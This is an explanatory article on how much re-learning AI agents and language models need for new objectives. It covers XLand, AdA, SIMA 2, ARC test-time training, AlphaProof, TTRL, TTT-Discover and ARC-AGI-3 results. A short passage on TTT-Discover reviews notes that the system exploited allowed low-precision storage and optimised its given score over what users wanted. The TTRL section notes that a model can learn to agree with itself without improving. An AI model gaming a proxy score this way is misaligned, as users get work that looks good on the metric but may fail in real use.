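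The agent receives a first-person view and its own goal, but not its reward or the other players' goals. The goal is an input to the network, as in a universal value function, so the same weights can serve many goals. The agent receives its goals in a code made for XLand. A commenter on *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, warned that people could easily overestimate this achievement if they thought the agent received them in language.

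### Five generations

Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to teach an agent much, so DeepMind's system tested each task before using it by running ten episodes with the agent and ten with a player that moved at random. It kept the task if the random player did badly, the agent reliably did better, and the agent rarely got a high score. Several agents trained at once, and the system periodically replaced the worse ones with copies of the better ones, including the better agents' thresholds for choosing tasks.

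Stooke and colleagues trained five generations of agents in this way, and each new generation began by imitating the best agent from the previous one. The first two generations earned a reward for achieving a goal, then for undoing it, then for achieving it again, which encouraged them to explore. The last three trained on the ordinary reward.

The final agent scored at least one point in 95% of the test games, none of which it had trained on. Most of the rest required it to make an opponent hold an object or stand on a particular floor, which even a person couldn't do without the opponent's help. Stooke and colleagues conclude that the agent scored in every game where scoring was possible. But one point out of 900 is a very low standard. By a stricter measure, the agent reached at least 82% of a reference score in 90% of the games. The reference score came from DeepMind's own agents, so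 it could be far below what perfect play would earn.

In the experiment most relevant to Millidge's argument, Stooke and colleagues changed the agent's goal partway through each of 500 episodes. The agent did almost as well as when its memory was wiped and it started over with the new goal, even though its goal had never changed during an episode in training. Millidge had said that this kind of switching at runtime takes a lot of resources. Here the agent lost little performance when it switched, because it had already done the necessary learning in training. The test used only goals with a single statement, and the other players stood still.

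### Where the agent failed

Stooke and colleagues also wrote 42 tasks by hand, many of them unlike anything the program would normally generate. The agent met its goal on an average of 585 out of 900 steps, at least 65% of the best possible score. In one task, it had to reach a pyramid on an upper floor with no ramp. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the edge, then froze the slab in place and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues say the agent may have been looking for a way up, or it may simply throw things when nothing else works.

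The agent shuffles objects until something works, and it seeks out the other player to see what that player is doing. Both heuristics can serve many goals, which supports the view that useful heuristics often depend more on the environment than on the goal.

In other hand-written tasks, the agent never scored. It fell into a chasm and got stuck, probably because the training worlds contained no inescapable places. It couldn't build several ramps in a row, and it failed when it had to lead another player, who was following it, onto a particular floor.

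Some extra training helped a great deal. Stooke and colleagues trained the agent for 100 million more steps on each of a selection of the hand-written tasks, then compared it with a new agent trained for the same number of steps from random weights.

| Agent | Score as a share of the 900-point maximum |
|---|---|
| New agent, 100 million steps | 9% |
| XLand agent, no extra training | 39% |
| XLand agent, 100 million extra steps | 77% |

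The new agent scored nothing on most of the tasks, while the XLand agent learned to lead its follower to the right floor. The extra training took about half an hour on eight third-generation TPUs, or roughly 4 TPU-hours. MuZero used 480 TPU-hours for each Atari game, but the tasks are too different for a direct comparison, and the half hour still included about five months of simulated play. A new agent might also have succeeded with a larger budget.

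The earlier training also took a lot of compute. At the reported speed, training one agent for 20 billion steps, the length of one set of comparison runs, would take about 890 TPU-hours, and each of the five generations contained several agents.

### Learning the rules during play

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) introduced DeepMind's next XLand agent, AdA, and added rules for transforming objects. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might disappear and be replaced by a purple cube. The game can hide some or all of these rules, so AdA has to experiment to learn them.

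In one task, the player must hold a black cube, but there isn't one. One hidden rule creates one from the right pair of objects, and another destroys the objects needed to make it. AdA gets several attempts, called trials, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world resets between trials, but AdA keeps its memory, so it can avoid a combination that went wrong last time. Its weights stay fixed throughout, as in RL².

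Bauer and colleagues tested what this ability depends on:

- **Memory.** An ordinary recurrent network could not adapt. Letting it look back at stored moments recovered most of the difference, and a transformer did best.
- **Choice of tasks.** Selecting tasks at the edge of the agent's ability worked much better than choosing them at random.
- **Size.** Performance improved as the transformer grew from 6 million to 265 million parameters, especially on the tasks where agents did worst. But the largest network did badly unless it first imitated a smaller trained one.
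- **Number of training tasks.** Agents did better with a pool of 25 billion tasks than with 200 million.
- **Number of trials.** Agents trained on at most six trials stopped improving after 13. With up to 24 trials in training and a longer memory, they kept improving for more than half an hour.

AdA improved with more trials on over 80% of 1,000 new tasks. Bauer and colleagues also compared it with 100 people on 30 hand-written tasks, after the people had practised on 23 others. Both improved over the first few trials, and AdA improved at least as quickly. The people reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. They solved a few tasks that AdA couldn't, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand.

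"Human timescale" describes only how quickly AdA learns a new task. The main single-player agent first trained for 100 billion steps, which is about 420 years of play at 7.5 steps a second.

The goals in AdA's world also vary much less than the number of tasks suggests. Its designers put the number of possible tasks at more than 10⁴⁰, but each goal is now a single relation or its negation. AdA receives the goal as six numbers: one for negation, one for the relation, and four for the shapes and colours of the two things it relates. With four relations and 13 possible things (twelve kinds of object and the player), there are at most 2 × 4 × 13 × 13 = 1,352 single-player goals. Nearly all the variety in the tasks comes from the landscapes and the rules. AdA is therefore good evidence that an agent can adapt quickly to a new environment, but much weaker evidence about new final goals. The rules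 do create many new subgoals, since making the required object can take up to four steps.

### From XLand to commercial games

Both XLand agents are now mainly of historical interest, but other researchers have made it possible to run this kind of experiment with much less compute. *XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) is an open-source version that replaces the 3D world with a simple grid and includes millions of ready-made tasks. Its baseline agents can train at millions of steps a second, compared with about 50,000 for each of the 2021 agents, though Nikulin and colleagues still found the tasks challenging. *Kinetix* (2024) extends open-ended training to physics-based control tasks.

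DeepMind's SIMA 2 takes goals in ordinary language and plays commercial video games by viewing the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. According to *SIMA 2* (2025), the agent is a version of Google's Gemini model trained mainly on recordings of people playing, then by reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks. In the games and research environments it trained on, it succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor and came close to experienced human players, though it was further behind them in combat and gathering resources.

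The SIMA team also tested the agent in two games it had not trained on, Minecraft and the Viking survival game ASKA, and reports robust generalisation to new environments. ASKA is the better test of an unfamiliar game because it first became available in 2024, whereas Gemini had already learned a lot about Minecraft from the internet.

SIMA 2 can also act in photorealistic worlds made by Genie 3, a model that generates an interactive environment from a description or an image. The team assessed the agent's performance in those worlds only qualitatively, so there is no success rate to compare with XLand's 95%.

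SIMA 2 can improve in a new world without human demonstrations. One Gemini model proposes tasks, SIMA 2 attempts them, and another model scores the attempts to provide a reward for further training. This is still retraining, but it automates the choice of rewards, which people made by hand for DreamerV3 in Minecraft. It should work best when a model can tell by watching whether the agent has achieved its goal.

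### New combinations and new kinds of objective

XLand gets its enormous number of tasks by combining a few parts. An agent that has learned to find spheres, carry cubes and stay near pyramids may never have been told to hold a purple sphere near a black pyramid, but that goal only combines things it has already practised. Walking in a circle, or holding the sphere for exactly ten seconds, would be a new kind of objective. XLand can't express either, because its goals describe only the present moment.

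The 2021 agent couldn't receive such an objective, and it couldn't discover one by trial and error because it didn't see its reward. AdA does see its reward, so it might work out an objective that its six numbers can't describe. Bauer and colleagues always gave AdA the goal, so their experiments don't show whether it would.

Some goals that can be stated in XLand also require skills the agent lacks. "The other player is on the red floor" is one of the simplest goals there, but the agent failed to lead its follower to the red floor until it had more training. Its training games had apparently never required it to influence another player in this way.

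Giving instructions in ordinary language largely removes the first limit, but the second remains. SIMA 2 understood an instruction to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", a new description of something it already knew how to do. ASKA has different graphics and mechanics from the training games, but it still involves gathering, crafting, building and fighting. A harder test would be to ask for something the training games never reward, such as losing a fight as slowly as possible.

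XLand does show that one network can serve opposite goals. Every relation in its grammar also has a negation, so the agent can use the same weights to keep two objects together or apart. Networks trained on Hex usually did badly when the winning condition was reversed, but unlike the XLand agent, they had practised only one of the two opposite goals.

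## Do reasoning systems now train on each problem they face?

Most reasoning systems don't. A commercial language model answers millions of questions with the same weights, much as AdA played unfamiliar games with its weights fixed. For some hard problems, though, researchers now let a system keep training after it has seen the question.

A language model can take on a new objective in three ways. It can read a description of the task, perhaps with a few examples, and reason to an answer without changing its weights. Its developers can fine-tune it for a whole domain, such as mathematics, and then use it on any problem in that domain. Or it can update its weights on the one problem it has to solve, which is called test-time training.

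The costs then fall in different places. Extending the earlier sum, the total is

C = P + D₁ + … + D_k + t₁ + … + t_N

P is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, and it is part of the shared computation F. Each D is the training for one domain, often by reinforcement learning, and each t is the computation for one problem. Even when the weights are fixed, t isn't zero, because a long chain of reasoning takes computation.

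### Seven minutes per puzzle

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, is a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows between two and seven pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. A rule might be to fill every closed shape with red.

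Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, started with the 8-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 3. They fine-tuned it on computer-generated puzzles, then trained it separately on each test puzzle. A puzzle with four examples gives four practice puzzles, each made by hiding the answer to one example and having the model predict it from the other three. Rotating the grids, reflecting them, swapping colours and reordering the examples produces many more, up to a limit of 250. The model went through this practice set twice. It then answered several rotated and reflected versions of the real puzzle, and a vote among the results selected the two answers that ARC's rules allow.

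On the 400 public validation puzzles, accuracy rose from 18.3% to 47.1%, though the voting may account for some of the gain. Using a stronger starting model raised accuracy to 53.0%, and adding a system that writes programs raised it to about 62%. The average person scores 60.2%. On a hidden set of puzzles, the combined system scored only 47.5%.

Akyürek and colleagues kept the cost down with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Where the original model uses a matrix of weights W, the adapted one uses

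W + BA

Here B is a tall, thin matrix and A a short, wide one. Suppose W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, with 16.8 million weights. At rank 128, the setting in the ARC experiments, B has 128 columns and A has 128 rows, so together they contain about a million numbers, or 6% as many as W.

Training a separate addition for each puzzle also avoids the interference that occurs in a network with many objectives. The original weights stay intact, so training on one puzzle can't damage performance on the next. In a test on 80 puzzles, a smaller model solved 29 with separate additions and 22 with one addition shared by all the puzzles. But on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 mostly verbal tasks, the shared addition did better. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that the model could easily use the instructions to tell those tasks apart, whereas all ARC puzzles look alike.

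LoRA reduces the number of weights that need adjusting, but the model still has to train. Training on 100 puzzles and answering them took about 12 hours on one A100 graphics processor, or seven minutes per puzzle. DreamerV3 needed 7.7 days on the same kind of processor to learn one Atari game, about 1,500 times as long as one puzzle took. But an Atari game is a much bigger task, and DreamerV3 started from random weights, while the ARC model had already trained on a vast amount of text and thousands of similar puzzles.

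The extra training doesn't help with every task. On BIG-Bench Hard, it raised average accuracy from 50.5% to 57.8% but lowered accuracy at evaluating logical expressions from 85.7% to 80.4%. Akyürek and colleagues think the method suits tasks with a hidden pattern better than tasks that need step-by-step calculation.

A later version of the paper lists a higher ARC score of 82.8% for o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, and the best scores on this first version of ARC are now close to 100%. Reasoning with fixed weights has therefore overtaken the 2024 form of test-time training. The newer models may still have needed preparation for ARC, since many of the puzzles are public and developers can train on similar ones. Researchers are still studying how much each kind of training contributes, as in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026).

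### How AlphaProof practises for one theorem

AlphaProof applies AlphaZero's method to mathematics. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe how it searches for proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A list of known facts and statements still to prove replaces the chess position, and a tactic, such as a command to simplify an expression, replaces the move. A network with 3 billion parameters provides a policy, which suggests tactics, and a value function, which estimates how many steps remain. A tree search uses both.

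Each theorem gives AlphaProof a new goal, but Lean's rules stay the same, and Lean computes the result of every tactic. AlphaProof is therefore a cleaner test of re-learning heuristics than Atari, where a new game changes how the environment works as well as how points are scored.

AlphaProof's general training used about 80 million formal statements, which a language model had translated from roughly a million problems in ordinary language. Half the time the system tried to prove a statement, and half the time it tried to disprove it, so one network learned to serve opposite goals. If the trained system can't prove a theorem by search alone, it can train further on that theorem:

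1. The language model Gemini writes variants of the target, including special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. For an inequality about four numbers, it might write the same inequality for two. Another program alters the assumptions and conclusions systematically.
2. Lean rejects variants that aren't properly written. Promising ones become the starting point for more, over as many as 15 rounds, until there are hundreds of thousands.
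3. A copy of the general prover tries to prove or disprove the variants and the target. It starts with small searches and allows larger ones for problems on which it has recently failed.
4. The copy trains on the steps of its successful proofs and disproofs, then tries again with the improved network. A quarter of its training data comes from human-written proofs and the general prover's own work, presumably so that it doesn't forget what it knew.
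5. Once it proves the target, it stops working on that target and its variants.

The variants matter because AlphaProof learns only from successful attempts. If it attempted only the target problem and failed every time, it would have nothing to learn from, like MuZero in Montezuma's Revenge. Proving an easier variant gives it something to learn from.

The table shows the share of problems solved in each of two sets, 258 past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad and 189 from the Putnam, an American competition for undergraduates. The budgets are averages per problem. A TPU-day is 24 TPU-hours, and the TPUs used here are much newer than AlphaZero's.

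| Method | Budget per problem | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search only | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Test-time training | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Test-time training | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The later gains took a lot of compute. AlphaProof used 500 TPU-days on each problem in the Olympiad set, or 129,000 in total, more than the 80,000 that its general reinforcement learning had taken. It solved about 38 more problems than it had with twelve-hour searches, at roughly 3,400 TPU-days for each additional problem.

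Gains were also smaller for some kinds of theorem. Hubert and colleagues report that the share of Olympiad algebra problems solved rose from 53.1% with the twelve-hour search to 72.6% with the largest training budget, while the share of combinatorics problems solved rose only from 13.5% to 20.3%.

AlphaProof also attempted the 2024 Olympiad soon after the problems came out. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand, and Gemini proposed answers where a problem asked for one. AlphaProof proved three of the five, including the hardest, which only five human contestants solved. Each proof took two to three days of test-time training. It solved neither of the two combinatorics problems. Another DeepMind program solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 out of 42 points, a silver-medal score.

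Before any of this, translating the training problems had taken about 100,000 TPU-days and the general reinforcement learning another 80,000, so D in the sum above is about 180,000 TPU-days. If t is 500, AlphaProof would have to work on 360 problems before the training for individual problems had used as much compute as the training for the domain.

### Learning from questions without answers

ARC's examples come with answers, and Lean can check whether a proof is correct. *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, proposes a way to train a language model on questions without supplying the answers. Unlike AlphaProof, it usually trains on a set of test questions together.

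The model answers each question many times, and training provisionally treats the most common answer as correct. Each attempt that gave this answer gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0. If five of ten attempts give 42, three give 40 and two give 36, training makes the model more likely to answer 42. *TTRL* reports that the trained model can do better than a majority vote of its original answers, and nearly as well as a model trained on the true answers.

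But if the right answer is 40, the same procedure trains the model to give a wrong answer. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer earns rewards and gains votes with every round. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that voting discards information about the less common answers, and that on complex problems the majority may share a systematic error. According to *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026), voting can also amplify noise when no answer has a clear lead.

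Researchers have proposed several remedies, such as checking answers with an outside tool or rewarding an answer only when agreement is strong. But *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the field lacks a formal account of when the model's own labels are reliable. Agreement is only a substitute for the real objective, so the model can learn to agree with itself very consistently without getting better at mathematics.

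### A new solution for about $500

TTT-Discover trains a language model on a single problem for which a program can score any proposed solution. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues applied it to mathematics, biology and software in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026). They trained OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-120b using LoRA at rank 32. In each of 50 rounds, the model made 512 attempts, a program scored them, and training adjusted the weights.

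Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, but someone looking for a record-breaking solution needs only one. TTT-Discover therefore maximises

J = log(average of e^(βR))

where R is an attempt's reward and β sets how strongly the best attempts count. Suppose one policy always scores 1, while another scores 2 on a tenth of its attempts and 0 on the rest. The first has the better average, 1 against 0.2. With β = 5, J is 5 for the first policy and about 7.7 for the second, so training would favour the second.

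The method also keeps a store of earlier solutions and usually starts new attempts from the promising ones. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested both parts on a competition to write the fastest program for a calculation used to predict protein structures. The table gives the best running time from each version on an H100, another Nvidia processor. The best human entry took 1,371 microseconds.

| Trains on the problem | Builds on earlier solutions | Best time (microseconds) |
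|---|---|---|
| No | No | 5,352 |
| Yes | No | 5,274 |
| No | Yes | 2,061 |
| Yes | Yes | 1,203 |

Building on earlier solutions helped more than training did, and training helped very little without it. The two together beat the best human. These results come from single runs, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might have improved the weaker versions.

In mathematics, TTT-Discover slightly lowered the best known bound on a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1955, from 0.380924 to 0.380876. But 25,600 independent attempts by the model without training on the problem also beat the old record, with 0.380906. The method would have won two past programming contests, although in one it started from another AI system's fifth-place solution. It failed to beat the record on a second mathematical inequality, only matched the best known results for packing circles into a square,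 and did not clearly beat the best human in another contest to write fast programs.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues estimate that a training run costs about $500. The model writes around 410 million tokens (pieces of words or code) in each run, so most of the computation probably goes into generating attempts. The estimate covers running and training the model, but presumably not the machines that test its programs.

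The invited reviewers were impressed but had reservations. The organisers of the programming competition pointed out that the winning program stored numbers at low precision, which the rules allowed but which might cause errors in full-scale use. Eric Sun, a biologist at MIT, commented on a program for cleaning up genetic data, saying that better benchmark scores might not lead to new biological insights. In both cases the system optimised the score it was given, which may differ from what a user wants.

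### Does training in one domain help in another?

If reinforcement learning in mathematics also made a model better at law or logistics, developers could pay for one D instead of several. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) tested this by training models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on Guru, a collection of problems in six domains.

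Mathematics, code and science readily improved when the model trained on other domains. All three are common in pretraining text, so this training may have drawn out skills the model already had. The other domains depended more on direct training. The study concludes that the effects of reinforcement learning are more specific to each domain than researchers had thought. Selecting training problems by difficulty improved results within a domain but reduced the benefit to others.

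Yuksekgonul and colleagues mention earlier work in which reinforcement learning on a single mathematics problem made a model better at other problems from the same collection. One problem can't teach much mathematics, so the training probably drew out skills the model had mostly learned in pretraining. If so, adding a domain may take little training when the pretraining text covers it well and much more when it doesn't.

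### Can preparation replace training on each problem?

AlphaProof's results suggest that heuristics learned in general training aren't always good enough for a new goal, even in a familiar environment. The system had practised on tens of millions of statements, yet it needed days of further training for each of the three Olympiad problems it solved.

But general training also improved AlphaProof a great deal. By the end of it, AlphaProof could solve about 30% of past Olympiad problems with only 300 search simulations each, which earlier versions couldn't do even with far more search. More recently, another language model scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 Olympiad, just enough for a gold medal. It wrote, checked and revised many candidate proofs, apparently without updating its weights for each problem. On ARC, too, models with fixed weights now do better than models with test-time training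 did in 2024.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues argue for waiting to train until the problem is known. A fixed model has to be trained for every problem it might be given, though it will be used on only some of them, and this limits how good it can be at any one. This is close to Millidge's point about the drawbacks of flexibility. The argument is strongest for a valuable problem that comes up once, such as finding a better mathematical bound. For a kind of problem that comes up every day, it makes more sense to train in advance and spread the computation over many uses.

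A system with fixed weights may also still have more to learn. A model that spends an hour on a problem may try an approach, see why it fails and use that knowledge in its next attempt. It stores what it learns in its written reasoning, as RL² stored what it learned in its memory. The agent in *Twin* wrote and corrected a program for each new game. In the sum above, t includes this kind of learning as well as weight updates.

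Advance training has removed much of the need to retrain on each problem, but mainly in domains where developers could collect many similar problems and check the answers automatically. TTT-Discover can't yet handle objectives that give only a pass or fail result, or that no program can score. AlphaProof gets around the first limit by practising on easier variants of a problem, but it still relies on Lean to check its proofs. If nobody can score an objective reliably, neither advance training nor test-time training has a dependable signal to learn from.

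## How does the cost compare with what people need to learn a skill?

People are the standard example of general intelligence, but they have to practise each new skill. A chess grandmaster who takes up the violin starts as a beginner. If having to learn again for each new objective showed that a system wasn't generally intelligent, people wouldn't qualify either. The amount of learning could still matter, and the obvious way to judge whether it is large is to compare it with how much people need.

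### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, who created ARC, builds this idea into his definition of intelligence. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* proposed judging general intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills instead of by its performance on particular tasks. The definition corrects for what the system already knew and how much practice it had. Very roughly,

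efficiency = skill gained / (prior knowledge + experience)

Suppose two people can both hold a conversation in Italian after 200 hours of lessons, but one of them already spoke Spanish. The one who didn't is the more efficient learner, because she started with less relevant knowledge.

Prior knowledge matters when comparing how efficiently people and machines learn. MuZero began with almost no knowledge of any game, while an adult learning a game brings a lifetime of experience. Counting only practice therefore makes MuZero look less efficient than it is. But there is no obvious way to add prior knowledge to hours of practice. The foundation's tests are designed to avoid the problem by requiring only basic knowledge that every player should have.

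### Ten years of Atari

MuZero trained on about 10.6 years of continuous play for each Atari game, which is roughly how long someone who sleeps eight hours a night has been awake by age 16. Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested a version that needed less play, but it still took 39 days of play per game. The five successes in the later MiniZero experiments took 69 hours of play each.

People can often play a simple video game reasonably well within minutes, partly because they recognize what the pictures show. In Montezuma's Revenge, where MuZero scored nothing, a person sees ladders, keys and skulls, and can guess that the ladders are for climbing and the skulls are dangerous before scoring any points. MuZero had to learn everything from the score, which never changed. People would presumably learn more slowly if meaningless shapes replaced the ladders and skulls.

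MuZero also got past a beginner's level, with a median score across the 57 games about 20 times the human tester's. A person would have to practise for much longer than a few minutes to score that high, and might never manage it.

### Games, hours, energy or money?

In chess, the comparison depends heavily on what one counts. AlphaZero played 44 million games in nine hours. The table compares AlphaZero with an imaginary player who plays 20,000 games over ten years of practising three hours a day. For energy, it uses the assumption in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that a brain runs on 20 watts. The other figures needed for the last two rows are invented: 100 watts for each of AlphaZero's chips, $1 an hour to rent one, and $20 an hour for the player's time.

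| What one counts | Human player | AlphaZero | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 20,000 | 44 million | Human |
| Time from start to finish | 10 years | 9 hours | AlphaZero |
| Hours of work | 11,000 | 45,000 TPU-hours | Human |
| Energy | 220 kWh | 4,500 kWh | Human |
| Money | $220,000 | $45,000 | AlphaZero |

AlphaZero needed thousands of times as many games as any person could use, but far less time. Real players vary enormously, but no plausible change to the assumptions would reverse these comparisons in the first two rows. Different prices could reverse the comparison in the last row.

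AlphaZero also became far stronger than the best human players. Anyone who has the trained network can copy it, whereas every new human player has to practise. If a million people use copies as chess partners, training costs a few cents per person at these prices.

The most useful measure of how much re-learning takes depends on the objective. The number of games may not matter in a fast simulator, but an agent that learns by running a hospital can't make 44 million attempts.

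### Games without familiar pictures

ARC-AGI-3 measures how much experience a player needs in an unfamiliar game. Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has up to five keys, a way to select a cell and sometimes an undo button. Nobody explains the controls or how to win. The first level is easy and works as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

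The designers allowed only what psychologists call core knowledge: that objects persist and collide, that things fall and bounce, that shapes have insides and outsides, and that some objects pursue goals. They left out numbers, letters, recognisable objects such as keys and flowers, and conventions such as green for "go". This makes the test fairer to machines than Montezuma's Revenge, though a language model still has to work out from a grid what people see at a glance.

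The foundation recruited members of the public in San Francisco and recorded 2,893 attempts by 486 people at 414 candidate games. The median successful attempt took 8.1 minutes. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two finished it, so the foundation's statement that people can solve all of the games doesn't mean that every person can. Designers revised games that people found too hard, so the final set somewhat favours human players.

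A player's score depends on the number of actions used. *VISTA* (2026) gives the formula in the official scoring program for each completed level as

S = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

Here a is the number of actions the AI system took and h is the human baseline, roughly the median number of actions among people who completed that level. If the human baseline is 10 actions and the system takes 100, it scores (10/100)², or 1%, on that level. Later levels count for more, and an unfinished level scores zero. In a game with five levels, a system that completes only the first three can score at most 40%.

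Squaring the ratio penalizes a system for trying things at random. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that a system that uses twice as many actions as people keeps only 25% of the credit, but can reason for as long as it likes without penalty. The score therefore measures how much experience of the game a system uses and ignores computation, so a system that thought for a day before each move could still get full marks.

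For each game, the foundation also compares the shortest solution it knows with the best result by first-time players on each level. The shortest solution assumes that the player already understands the game, so the difference estimates how many actions people needed to learn it. This is close to a direct measure of re-learning effort, but it includes learning each game's new rules as well as its new objective.

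### From 0.5% to 99.9%

Scores rose extremely quickly in 2026:

| When | Model | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official | 0.50% |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Official | 30.2% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own settings | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

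The Claude models come from Anthropic and the GPT models from OpenAI. The first figure depends slightly on the scoring rules. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported 0.25% for the same Claude model under the original rules, which compared each system with the second-best of ten people. The best score then was 0.37%, from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Under either set of rules, the best models scored close to zero in March.

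The last two rows show Astra's results on the same games with two different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes each screen to the model and sends its moves back. With the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves Astra's internal reasoning between moves and summarises older parts of a long game, using features that OpenAI built for its models.

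The difference is like that between remembering what you were thinking a moment ago and relying on notes. Human testers kept their memories, so the Provider Adapter result is arguably the fairer comparison with people. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because it treats them all alike.

OpenAI had already complained about this in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which described a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under official conditions. With retained reasoning and summaries, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the overall score rose from 7.8% to 38.3%, nearly fivefold. OpenAI claimed only a tripling, so the two scores may not cover exactly the same games.

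Chollet replied that general-purpose settings are fair if every customer can use them and nobody developed them for the test. He objects to harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark. For example, *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a harness built by researchers at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game, but on another the model scored 0% with or without it. The researchers' work had probably replaced much of the learning that the test was supposed to measure.

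ARC Prize found that Astra, with the Provider Adapter harness and its highest reasoning setting, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The score doesn't measure the full difference, because each level's score is capped at 115%, which a system reaches once it uses about 7% fewer actions than people.

A machine can now learn some unfamiliar games from less experience than a typical successful human player needs. ARC Prize had expected machines to still need many more actions than people even after they could solve the games, but its analysis suggests that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do.

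The people had little reason to save actions, though. They received a fixed fee and $5 for each game they finished, so pressing a key to see what happened may have made more sense than thinking first. They also had no notepad.

Astra cost much more than the human testers. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games in that set. ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 per attempt, plus the $5 bonus. Even if only two of every ten attempts succeeded, each human solution would cost about $69.

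ARC Prize also estimates that the electricity equivalent of a person's brain activity costs 0.067 cents per attempt. Comparing that with Astra's $342 would be unfair, because OpenAI's prices cover far more than electricity. Higher effort didn't always cost more. With the Standard harness, Astra cost $48,090 and scored 38.6% at medium effort, but cost $26,098 and scored 62.7% at the highest effort, perhaps because it wasted fewer moves.

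### How much practice had the models already had?

Chollet's correction for experience is hard to apply to these results because the companies don't publish everything they train on. The foundation suspects that models had a lot of practice at its two earlier benchmarks. Those puzzles represent colours as numbers, and Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta in its reasoning, although the prompt didn't explain the code or mention ARC. A company can also use a model to generate and solve millions of similar puzzles, then train the model on the solutions. The model may then have little left to learn when it is given a test puzzle.

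The same may have happened with ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public and could have trained it on similar games, though there is no proof that it did. The ARC Prize team credits better reasoning instead.

Some evidence for the suspicion comes from Witness, a private collection of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5's improvement over its predecessor was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game built from common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games with common mechanics, but his test can't show what Anthropic trained the model on.

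Astra appeared even later, so the same doubt applies to it. Its result would still be informative if it had practised on similar games. The scored games were private and designed to differ from the public ones, so Astra probably had to work out at least some of the rules as it played. But if it had practised on a million puzzle games, it would resemble a person who has played puzzle games since childhood, and its result would be weaker evidence of how fast it could learn something completely different.

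### Should evolution and childhood count?

Evolution shaped the human testers' brains over hundreds of millions of years, and each tester spent a childhood learning how objects move and what other people want. If pretraining counts as part of what a language model needs to learn a game, this preparation arguably counts as part of what the testers needed.

In the earlier sum, evolution and childhood would belong to F, along with pretraining, and only c would measure the effort of learning the next game. By that measure, the human testers needed a few minutes for a typical ARC-AGI-3 game, Astra needed fewer actions than they did, and MuZero needed ten years of play for an Atari game. People who compare an adult's few minutes with the training of a network that starts from random weights are unfairly comparing one learner's marginal figure with another's total.

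Childhood is a closer parallel to pretraining than evolution is. A child stores much of what she experiences, as a language model stores much of its training data in its weights. Evolution can pass on only what fits in the genome, so a newborn inherits no memory of her ancestors' lives. But evolution also produced a brain that learns well, and in that respect it resembles the outer loop in meta-learning or the human research that produced MuZero's algorithm. Neither childhood nor evolution can be sensibly converted into TPU-hours.

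This shared preparation seems useful for many different goals, since the core knowledge that ARC-AGI-3 allows is mostly about the environment. But evolution also gave people desires, which may make some skills easier to practise than others. Most people would get bored learning to sort gravel by weight, though they could still learn it quickly if someone paid them enough.

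## Is the agent the trained system or the system with its learning process?

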